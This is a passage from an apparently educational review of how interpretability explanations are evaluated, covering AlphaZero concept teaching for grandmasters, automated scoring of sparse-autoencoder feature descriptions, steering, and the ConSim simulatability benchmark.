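Changing the concepts had no significant effect on the players' accuracy. Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of moves where they used the sliders and 77.1% of moves where they didn't. But the first figure counts agreement with any of the model's suggestions, before or after a change, so using the sliders gave players more chances to match. They could also adjust the sliders until the model suggested the move they had already chosen. Agreement with the model's original suggestion was almost the same with the sliders (76.7%) as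 without them (77.1%).

The experts showed a different pattern. When they left the concepts alone, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the photographs. When they changed concepts, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues suggest that making changes helped experts trust the model to the right degree. Experts may instead have changed concepts mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis. Overall accuracy was about the same for experts who made changes, at 78.6% compared with 78.0%.

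The experts' changes generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Only 14 of the 93 changes altered the diagnosis. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the model and the experts weight the same concepts differently. An expert can recognise a concept and correct its value but still be wrong about how that value will affect the model's diagnosis.

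Furby and colleagues didn't ask anyone to predict the model's response before moving a slider, so they can't say how often people were wrong about it. Agreement with the model doesn't measure this, because someone who understands a model well may often disagree with it, knowing when it makes mistakes.

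## Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

The dermatologists in Furby and colleagues' study already knew the concepts the model used. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether experts can learn concepts that a model uses but people may not have yet. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four of the world's best players. All four did better on new positions afterwards. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), they call the result a proof of concept.

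### Finding a concept in AlphaZero's plans

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search procedure that explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the concepts behind plans that last several moves, so they used both parts.

The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale, the standard rating of chess strength, so the stronger one would be expected to score about 61% against the other. Any concept that explains why their moves differed is likely to be one AlphaZero learned late in training.

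For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues ran the positions in these lines through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. Call them zₜ⁺ after t moves of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ after t moves of a rejected line. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t

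Minimising the sum pushes most entries of v to zero, which keeps the concept concise. A vector of all zeros would meet the conditions as written, so the calculation needs a rule to exclude it. If v·z takes the values 2, 3 and 5 along the preferred line and 2, 1 and 1 along the rejected one, v may represent something AlphaZero was trying to increase, such as the activity of its pieces. For things a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

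Many vectors can satisfy the conditions from a single pair of lines. Schut and colleagues therefore added rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, which makes it less likely that v fits by accident or mixes several ideas. They also ignored pairs of lines that scored about equally in the search, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

Schut and colleagues searched two late layers where the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than those from grandmasters' games. The counts were 8,269 and 7,857 in layer 19, and 6,771 and 6,544 in layer 23. They take this as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge that people lack. But an extra direction is not necessarily an idea worth learning, and some of the vectors they found applied to only one position.

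### Keeping what another network can learn

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, which someone else should be able to learn and use. To test this, they first looked for prototypes of each concept. These are other positions where the same vector v gives higher values along AlphaZero's preferred line than along a rejected one.

They then used the prototypes to teach a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they chose the latest version that agreed with the final AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so the student could play chess but apparently didn't know the concept. They trained the student on some of the prototypes to match the final version's move probabilities, then measured how often the two chose the same move on prototypes the student hadn't seen.

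Schut and colleagues also trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved less than students trained on prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached the level AlphaZero had reached after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

However, the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions than the students trained on random positions did. Part of the benefit must therefore have been general, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the concept the prototypes shared.

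### Comparing concepts with human games

A concept that a network can learn may still be one that every grandmaster knows. Schut and colleagues therefore used SVD to find the main directions in the activations from human games, and did the same for AlphaZero's games. They tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions of each kind:

novelty = error with k human directions − error with k AlphaZero directions

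A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The score compares two collections of games, so it is only indirect evidence of what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely play it because it looks too risky. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece, but argue that it can still be novel in the kinds of position where AlphaZero applies it.

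### Four players and their scores

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut and colleagues report the players' scores anonymously. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same ones.

The players first solved four positions per concept, 12 or 16 in total, to establish a baseline. They then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved a similar number of new positions based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned positions to the first and last sets. The players had a fixed amount of time to learn the concepts because their availability was limited.

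Schut and colleagues did not tell the players what the concepts were or which positions illustrated the same concept. The researchers had no names for the concepts and thought that any description in words would make a new idea sound like an old one. The players summarised their reasoning at each stage. A position counted as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's solution.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
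|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 13 of 52 positions (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). The last row has a small inconsistency, because the journal version gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16, not 7 of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

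The players described AlphaZero's ideas as "clever" and "something new", but also as complicated and hard to spot. In one position, the grandmaster chose to develop a bishop to e3, a natural move by ordinary principles. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further, to g5, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so White can later come out ahead by giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn move.

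A second position for this concept looks different. AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king to gain space. One grandmaster called the queen move useful but the plan that follows "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four positions before the teaching phase and two of four new ones afterwards.

### Better play as a test of understanding

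The husky and wolf classifier in the study by Colin and colleagues relied on the background, so someone who learned to predict it and adopted its rule would be worse at recognising wolves. AlphaZero, by contrast, is stronger than any grandmaster, so a player who adopts its ideas should play better. The test can therefore show whether people can use a concept for their own purposes.

The grandmaster study also tests every step from the activations to the reader. The players could apply a concept to new positions only if its vector captured something general and the example positions presented it well. The word intrusion test can't detect a vector that captures nothing general, and reconstruction error can't detect poor examples.

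But the score still measures agreement with the model's output. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests testing whether someone understands a superhuman chess concept by asking them to predict whether it is present in a new position, or by measuring the result of using it, such as a rise in their Elo rating. Schut and colleagues used neither test and instead counted how often the players found AlphaZero's move. A player could therefore be marked wrong for choosing a strong alternative, or gain points without playing better by learning the kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to choose.

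The new positions were also similar to the old ones. As *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out, the analysis covered only standard chess. A harder test could use Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The neural chess program in that paper is rated 2750 in standard chess but drops close to amateur level in Chess960, so success on familiar kinds of position does not guarantee success on others.

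### What the players may have learned

Four players is a very small sample, and the statistics are weaker than they look. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But by their own counts, scores rose on eight concepts and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 positions, so the standard error would have to be at least 0.32. The average gain could still be significant, but a sign test, which counts only the rises and falls, gives p = 0.11. Both calculations treat the 13 concepts as independent, although only four people produced all the results.

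The study had no control group, so the gain may not come from the teaching. The players may have improved because they had more practice with this kind of puzzle by the end. The last set of positions may also have been easier by chance, since each concept had only four positions in each set. Every player studied different concepts, so no two players can be compared on the same positions.

Schut and colleagues discuss a more specific alternative, that seeing AlphaZero's solutions primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that world-class players are less susceptible to this because they routinely look for such moves. That is plausible, but the players solved only a quarter of the first set, so a hint about what sort of move to expect could still have helped them a lot. The student networks' results also suggest that AlphaZero's solutions can improve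 play beyond the concept being taught.

A player could also have learned a rule that only overlaps with the concept. For example, "look for a quiet move that improves a piece before attacking" fits both positions described above. The concept applied in every test position, so a player who used this rule everywhere would never lose points for using it in the wrong place. Adding similar-looking positions that call for the obvious move would help to distinguish learning the concept from learning such a rule. Schut and colleagues write that what the two positions have in common is "perhaps not immediately clear". They tried to clarify it by linking the concept to human-labelled ones, and found connections to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these are too broad to identify the idea a player needs to learn.

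According to the Lichess post, the players may already have known the concepts. Grandmasters know that it can be useful to provoke a weakness. But to see why the bishop should go to g5 first, they have to calculate a long variation and notice how much one pawn matters at the end of it. On this view, they missed the move because AlphaZero calculates better, and the solutions may have taught them only which variations deserve more time.

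To settle this, researchers could give two groups the same final test. One group would first study solutions for the tested concepts, and the other would study equally surprising solutions for different concepts. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would be general. Schut and colleagues call for a larger study and suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them. They have published the example positions, but not AlphaZero's code or the players' individual answers, so other researchers can't check the scoring or repeat the extraction on the same program.

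### An experiment with a known rule

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, had the control group that the chess study lacked. Their 1,155 participants played a game of ten moves through a network of links, each worth between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the most valuable links later. People rarely find this strategy because they tend to avoid immediate losses, but a learning algorithm found it after a few minutes of training.

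Brinkmann and colleagues randomly assigned people to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first eight players were machines. People in later generations chose a player from the previous generation, watched and copied that player's moves, then played on new networks. The control populations did the same but had only people to learn from, so practice and watching others couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

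Only one of the 600 people in the control populations discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In nine of the 15 populations that started with machines, people used the strategy in every later generation, even after the machines were gone. Every network was new, so memorising a route didn't help.

The researchers knew the rule in advance, so they could also check whether people had learned it or a different one. They asked players to describe their strategy, and three people coded the answers. In each generation that followed the machines, about 30% to 50% of players mentioned accepting losses, compared with almost none in the control populations. The rest may have copied the pattern without being able to state it, or may not have learned it.

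The participants learned the strategy "accept a loss now for a bigger gain later", which is far simpler than anything in the grandmasters' puzzles. They learned it by watching a machine play, without any concept extracted from its activations. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that people can learn a machine's strategy from examples and apply it to new cases. It does not show whether AlphaZero's concept vectors helped the grandmasters more than any other selection of its best moves would have.

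## Scoring descriptions of language-model features

Schut and colleagues deliberately gave the grandmasters no written descriptions of AlphaZero's concepts. But researchers who study language models usually attach a short description, such as "legal terms", to each unit, or feature, of an SAE. An SAE can have a million features, too many for people to describe, so one language model writes the descriptions and another scores them.

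The scoring model's task is similar to that of the people in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, who predicted which new photographs would activate a unit. The model is given a sentence instead of images, so the score depends on both the concept and its wording. Each score covers only one feature.

### Describing neurons with GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the procedure at OpenAI for single neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model than GPT-4. GPT-4 first reads the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, along with the activation of each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short description. A second copy of GPT-4 receives only the description and predicts the activation of every token in other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations p and the real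 activations a:

score = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ (a − ā)² × Σ (p − p̄)²), summed over all tokens

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A perfect prediction scores 1, and one unrelated to the real activations scores about 0. Predictions that are all double the real activations still score 1, because correlation ignores scale.

Bills and colleagues call the second copy a simulator. It predicts the activations of one neuron, whereas the simulators in simulatability tests predict the output of the task model.

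Most neurons rarely activate, so a random sample of text contains few cases to predict. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that the OpenAI team therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of random and strongly activating texts. In layer 10, neurons averaged 0.147 on this mixture, while directions that the team had optimised to be easy to describe averaged 0.718.

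According to OpenAI's post of the same title, over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons (roughly 0.3%) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, possibly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, a problem that SAEs are meant to reduce.

Even a high score shows only that a description fits the texts that activate a neuron, not that it explains what the neuron does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might make the rest of the network start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested descriptions against both the texts that activate neurons and the neurons' effects. Even the descriptions made with the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how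 the model used the concepts described.

### The score in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of eight tests for SAEs, uses a simpler version called detection, adapted from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The scoring model, or judge, predicts only whether each text activates the feature, not the activation of every token.

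For each feature, a language model first writes a description from activating texts in which the active tokens are highlighted. The judge, GPT-4o mini, then sees the description and 14 new texts in random order, without highlighting. Two of them activate the feature most strongly, two come from a sample that favours higher activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct answers, which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write as:

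score = (1/M) Σ 1(ŷₘ = yₘ), summed over the M texts

Here yₘ is 1 if text m activates the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ŷₘ is the judge's answer. Suppose a feature is described as "legal terms" and none of the ten random texts activates it. If the judge recognises three of the four activating texts and wrongly picks one random text, it is right on 3 + 9 = 12 of the 14 texts, and the score is 12/14, or 0.86.

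A judge that answered "no" every time would be right on ten texts and score 0.71 without reading the description, so a score of 0.86 is only halfway between this baseline and a perfect result.

Random texts also make the test lenient towards descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Given the overly broad description "the word stop", the judge could still get all 14 right, because few random texts contain "stop". The overly narrow description "stop after don't" would lose points on any activating text with "won't". EleutherAI notes a similar bias in the correlation score of Bills and colleagues.

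### Separating the feature from its description

As with topics and their word lists, a low score can mean that the feature is incoherent, that its description is bad, or that the judge misapplied a good description. A researcher who sees only the score doesn't know whether to train a better SAE or write a better description.

A high score can be misleading too. The rotation of "law" and "medicine" produced a mixture that activates on both attorneys and surgeons. A language model could describe the mixture as "legal or medical terms", and a judge could use that description to predict its activations well. The description would be accurate even though the concept space had merged two ideas a reader would want to keep separate.

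Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test a feature's interpretability without using a description of it. They also question the assumption that every interpretable feature has a meaning that fits in a sentence. In their view, a feature is interpretable if a person can tell which texts activate it.

Their test adapts word intrusion to whole passages. The reader sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and their active tokens are highlighted. The fifth is an intruder that activates other features but not this one, and a similar number of its tokens are highlighted at random. A reader who guessed would find the intruder 20% of the time.

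Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages activated the feature most strongly. Their accuracy was over 80% for one third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

They then compared their accuracy on each feature with automatic scores. One of these scores is fuzzing, in which the judge sees a text with highlighted tokens and decides whether the tokens fit the description.

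| Automatic score | Uses a description | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model finds the intruder | No | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.69 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.50 |
| Similarity of activating passages | No | 0.48 |

Detection, the type of score used in *SAEBench*, agreed only moderately with the human results. Faulty descriptions may explain part of the gap, but so may the difference in tasks, since the language model that looked for intruders did the same task as the people. Like the intruder task, the method in the last row uses no descriptions, but it did worst. It measures similarity with a small model that is largely insensitive to which tokens are highlighted.

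The human scores are rough. They come from the two researchers who designed the test, and with 10 to 20 questions per feature, a typical score has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Removing the description also doesn't isolate the feature completely, because the test still presents it through highlighted passages. A feature that depends on something earlier in a document might look meaningless in a 32-token passage. For anyone who plans to give readers written descriptions, the intruder test is best used alongside detection. If a feature scores well on the intruder test but badly on detection, the problem is more likely to be the description than the feature.

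### Features that miss matching texts

A description can be too broad, fitting every text that activates a feature but also many that don't. Detection rarely reveals this because its test texts either activate the feature or are chosen at random, and random texts seldom match the description.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps. They showed a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, without any description, and asked it to write ten new passages like them. They then ran the new passages through the network:

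sensitivity = new passages that activate the feature / all new passages

The main experiment used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on the *SAEBench* measure, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Across all 2,061 features in the analysis, the correlation between the *SAEBench* score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

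The new passages might have failed to activate the feature because the language model wrote them badly. To check, Tian and colleagues had people compare single passages with a set that did activate the feature, without telling them where each passage came from. People rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the set, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature. They rated only one of the 62 failed passages "unrelated". The failed passages were therefore good examples of what the feature seemed to represent, even though they didn't activate it.

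The 82 features are only 6% of those with high scores, and some may be included by chance. With ten passages per feature, a feature that responds to 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time. But the study probably also leaves out some of the worst cases, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. These exclusions removed 79% of the sample from the million-feature SAE.

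Larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. One known cause of missed texts is feature absorption, which comes from training an SAE to keep few features active. If an SAE has separate features for mathematics and algebra, it can use fewer active features by keeping the mathematics feature inactive on texts about algebra.

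Someone who trusts the description will draw the wrong conclusion from such a feature. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" stays inactive, a reader may assume that the model didn't detect that a request was harmful, when it may have done so through a different feature.

### How much the score depends on the procedure

Karvonen and colleagues note that automatic interpretability scores have struggled to distinguish between kinds of SAE. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are stable enough for such comparisons. They scored the features of SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the procedure at a time:

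- the text collection: general web text, Wikipedia or computer code
- the random sample of activating texts
- the language model that writes the description
- the wording of the description, with its meaning unchanged

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

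If the variance between features is 0.03 and changing the procedure adds a variance of 0.01 within each feature, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues consider that good and anything below 0.5 poor. The table gives the results for detection and for simulation, their name for the 2023 correlation score. ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero when the scores contain no stable differences.

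| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Sample of texts | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description made little difference to the scores, but using a new random sample of texts changed them almost completely. The top ten features by detection score on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random selections would. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features from one run may therefore be picking them largely by luck.

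Score changes between text collections are less clear to interpret. Specialised features could explain some of them, since a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. However, scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text, where this explanation is less likely.

van der Ben and colleagues conclude that procedural choices account for more of the variation than the type of SAE does. For detection on Apertus, the choice of text collection accounted for 50% and the type of SAE for at most 11%. This doesn't prove that the scores miss real differences between SAEs, because the SAEs may have been about equally interpretable. Averages are also more stable than scores for single features. On Pythia, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four text collections. *SAEBench* scores 1,000 features per SAE,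 so much of the random error should cancel out in its averages.

Small differences between papers' average scores are hard to interpret if the papers used different texts. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random samples and reporting how much the scores change. They used a slightly different formula for detection and only one judge, so their exact figures may not apply to *SAEBench*.

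### High scores without reading the description

A stable score may still measure the wrong thing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that simple rules that ignore the descriptions can do better than language models on some of these tests.

The clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with their descriptions and scores. It had stored fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The activating texts were 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the token with the highest activation was exactly in the middle. The highlighting on those texts therefore usually included the middle token, while the highlighting on texts that didn't activate the feature almost never did.

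Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is highlighted. To compare it with the language models, he used balanced accuracy, which gives activating and non-activating texts equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of activating texts answered "yes" + share of the others answered "no")

The middle-token rule scored 0.979 without using the descriptions, while the language models, which did read them, averaged 0.838. Another rule, which uses only the number of highlighted tokens, scored 0.969. The website had not stored the highlighting, so Chen reconstructed it from the software. If the highlighted positions on non-activating texts were random instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880.

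The 2023 test has a different shortcut, because its published data list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting a high activation for every token in those five texts, and zero elsewhere, gives an average correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. GPT-4 couldn't have used this shortcut because it never saw the order of the texts, but the result shows that a correlation of 0.227 requires little understanding.

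*SAEBench* doesn't highlight tokens for its judge, so rules based on highlighting can't work there. But a judge that always answers "no" can still score 0.71 on its test, though the same answers would score only 0.5 under balanced accuracy.

These shortcuts would matter most if language models used them. On Neuronpedia items where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, the models rarely made the same mistake, but there were only 16 such items per model. Chen also found no clear evidence that the shortcuts change which features score highest. He scored 49 features with Jev, a commercial model, on the stored texts and on new texts cut at random positions. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.478 on the stored texts and 0.331 on the new ones, but the features ranked similarly on both, with a rank correlation of 0.732.

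On the new texts, giving Jev the descriptions of other features reduced its score from 0.331 to 0.013. This control has the same purpose as the no-explanation baseline in simulatability studies, and the drop shows that the right descriptions helped Jev. A small model that Chen trained on the stored texts scored 0.526 with descriptions and 0.438 when he trained it without any. Most of its apparent ability to use descriptions came from how the texts had been prepared.

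### Interpretability and steering

Researchers also use features to steer a language model, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes so that the text moves towards a concept. To steer with feature f, they add its direction v to the activations x:

x′ = x + α m v

Here m sets a typical size for the feature, such as its highest activation, and α controls the strength. If the description is right, strengthening a feature described as "cake" should make the model write about cake.

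Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three language models to find out whether interpretable SAEs are better for steering. They measured interpretability with the *SAEBench* score. To measure steering, they had a language model give each text separate ratings from 0 to 2 for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a text rated 0 on any of them scores 0.

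The interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. This means that in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation also varied with sparsity. It was 0.54 for SAEs with about 50 active features per token, and close to zero or negative for those with more than 500.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most affected the model's confidence in its next token. Selecting these features raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328. Across all 90 SAEs, the correlation between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering score was −0.07, which is not significantly different from zero. They conclude that interpretability and usefulness are no longer linked for the best steering features.

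That conclusion goes further than the result supports. If one SAE improves from 0.1 to 0.3 and another from 0.2 to 0.4, the first has the larger percentage gain but the second is better for steering. A correlation with the gain therefore can't establish how interpretability relates to the final score. The original correlation of 0.298 is better evidence, and it suggests that interpretability is a weak guide to steering. This makes sense because detection covers only the texts that activate a feature, while steering depends on the feature's effect on the output.

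### From one description to thousands

A reader who does very well on each description may still be unable to use them together. Suppose an SAE has 16,000 features, of which 80 are active on a given token, and a reader recognises every active feature and correctly rules out 99% of the inactive ones. This reader would score about 0.99 on the *SAEBench* test. But the reader would also mistake about 159 of the 15,920 inactive features for active ones, so two thirds of the roughly 239 features they thought were active would be inactive.

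Errors of this kind can change what the model does. In an earlier experiment, Paulo and Belrose replaced real feature activations with values that a language model predicted from the descriptions, then let the task model continue. With good enough predictions, the task model would have worked almost as well as before, but the results were mostly negative.

Predicting the output would be even harder for a person. In the experiment, the rest of the task model computed the output from the predicted activations, but a person would also need to know each feature's importance, which the descriptions don't include. Detection scores would not show whether readers can predict the occupation classifier's answers either, even though it has only 20 concepts and their importance is marked.

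## ConSim: ranking explanation methods by prediction accuracy

*ConSim* tests the whole explanation, unlike a detection score. Poché and colleagues posted the paper in January 2025 and published it that summer in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They argue that existing metrics often score only the concept space and neglect how well an explanation communicates the chosen concepts to users. In their test, a language model reads explanations of a classifier and predicts the classifier's outputs on new texts. They rank explanation methods by how accurate those predictions are.

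NMF ranked first, while PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation. But when the simulator could see the real class names, even the best methods made no clear difference to its accuracy.

### The three phases

Poché and colleagues adapted the protocol that Colin and colleagues had used with people, in which participants see explanations during training but not during the test.

In the initial phase, the simulator reads a description of the task and the list of classes. Some prompts add a global explanation, which gives the words for each concept and the concepts that matter most for each class. In the learning phase, the simulator sees 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, in some prompts with a local explanation of each output. In the evaluation phase, it receives 20 new texts without explanations, which would leak the answers, and predicts the output for each one. The score is the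 share of correct predictions:

simulatability = (1/20) Σ 1(Ψ(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)), summed over the 20 evaluation texts

Here f is the classifier and Ψ is the simulator. If they agree on 13 of the 20 texts, the score is 65%. Each text changes the score by five percentage points, so the score from a single prompt is very coarse.

For each classifier and dataset, Poché and colleagues chose 40 texts that covered the classes evenly, including 20 that the classifier had got wrong. They divided the texts at random between learning and evaluation. A simulator that always gives the true class therefore scores only about 50%, and must predict some of the classifier's mistakes to do better. This makes it easier to tell good explanations from bad ones. But the score doesn't show how often the simulator would be right on ordinary texts, because a trained classifier normally makes far fewer mistakes.

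Poché and colleagues' sample prompt begins with "You are a classifier" and instructs the simulator to give the class of each text, without mentioning that there is another classifier to imitate. The simulator has to infer from the examples that many of the labels are wrong and that it should reproduce such mistakes. Prompts without a learning phase don't include these examples.

### Ten kinds of prompt

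Poché and colleagues used five combinations of these elements. Two are no-explanation baselines, and the other three add explanations:

| Prompt | Global explanation | 20 texts with outputs | Local explanations | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NE1 | no | no | no | – |
| E1 | yes | no | no | NE1 |
| NE2 | no | yes | no | – |
| E2 | yes | yes | no | NE2 |
| E3 | yes | yes | yes | NE2 |

Each explanation prompt has a baseline that differs only in the explanation. Comparing E2 with NE1 would be misleading, since any improvement might come from the 20 examples.

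Each combination also has an anonymised version, which brings the total to ten. In these prompts, generic labels replace the class names, so "surgeon" becomes "Class_0". Language models can already sort biographies by occupation about as well as a classifier trained for that task, so a simulator can answer from this task prior without using the explanation. When the labels are anonymous, it must first infer what they stand for from the examples or the explanation.

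### Putting concepts into words and signs

Poché and colleagues compared two kinds of concept interpretation. The first, used in the sample explanation, is a list of top words, which they chose from words that appear often enough in the dataset.

For the second, they asked OpenAI's o1 model to propose concepts that might be relevant to the task, along with sentences that illustrate each one. They ran the sentences through the classifier and gave each extracted concept the proposed label whose sentences activated it most on average:

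label of concept i = the label j with the highest average of t(h(x))ᵢ over its sentences x

The labels are ordinary phrases such as "patient care", which look easier to understand than a list of words, but o1 generates them without information about what the classifier has learned. A list of concepts relevant to occupations probably wouldn't include Indian names and places, so concept 14 from the sample explanation would get whichever label fit least badly. Several concepts can also get the same label.

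The prompts express concept importance with one or two plus or minus signs. Minus signs mark concepts that count against an output and use the same thresholds as the plus signs described earlier. Poché and colleagues used signs because they consider language models poor at comparing numbers. In preliminary tests, signs also worked better than numbers or words such as "high" and "low". They acknowledge that the thresholds are arbitrary.

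Local and global explanations can give the same concept opposite signs, so a simulator that takes both literally gets conflicting evidence about a class. In the sample explanation printed by Poché and colleagues, concepts 1 and 9 both count towards "surgeon" globally, and concept 9 has the words "surgeon, neurosurgery, surgery, surgeons, surgical". But when the classifier labels a biography of a man with a genetic condition "surgeon", the local explanation gives both concepts a minus sign and gives a plus sign only to the concepts for teachers and journalists.

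For each method and dataset, Poché and colleagues tried up to seven concept-space sizes between 3 and 500 concepts and picked the best one using two extra sets of 40 texts. The best size was often far above the limit of 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed for people. But the simulator's prompt omits concepts too weak to pass the threshold, so even a space of 500 concepts can produce a short explanation.

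### Ranking methods by votes

Scores from different settings aren't directly comparable. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two classes and 10% of the time with ten, so a score of 55% can be poor with two classes and good with ten. Poché and colleagues therefore compare methods only within a setting, where the dataset, classifier, prompt type and everything else except the method are the same. They combine the results with Copeland's method, a voting system, counting each setting's ranking of the methods as one ballot.

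For every pair of methods, the one with the higher score in a setting gets 2 points and the other gets 0. If they tie, each gets 1. A method's win rate against another is its share of the available points. The ranking then depends on how many methods it matches or beats:

rank = number of methods + 1 − number of methods against which the win rate is at least 50%

The count includes the method itself, with a win rate of 50%, so a method that beats all the others has rank 1.

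Suppose two explanation methods, A and B, and a no-explanation baseline get these scores in five settings:

| Setting | A | B | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 2 | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 75% | 70% | 65% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 65% |
| Average | 64% | 68% | 65% |

A gets 8 of the 10 points against B and 8 of 10 against the baseline, so it ranks first. B also gets 8 of 10 against the baseline and ranks second. A has the lowest average accuracy of the three because it does very badly in the fifth setting, but this doesn't change its rank because a large loss counts the same as a narrow one. A developer who chose A for its rank would do worse on average than with no explanation.

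The method discards the size of differences twice. It first turns each difference in accuracy into a win or a loss, then treats a win rate of 51% like one of 99%. Poché and colleagues therefore also report the average difference in accuracy for each pair, which readers need to tell whether a higher rank matters.

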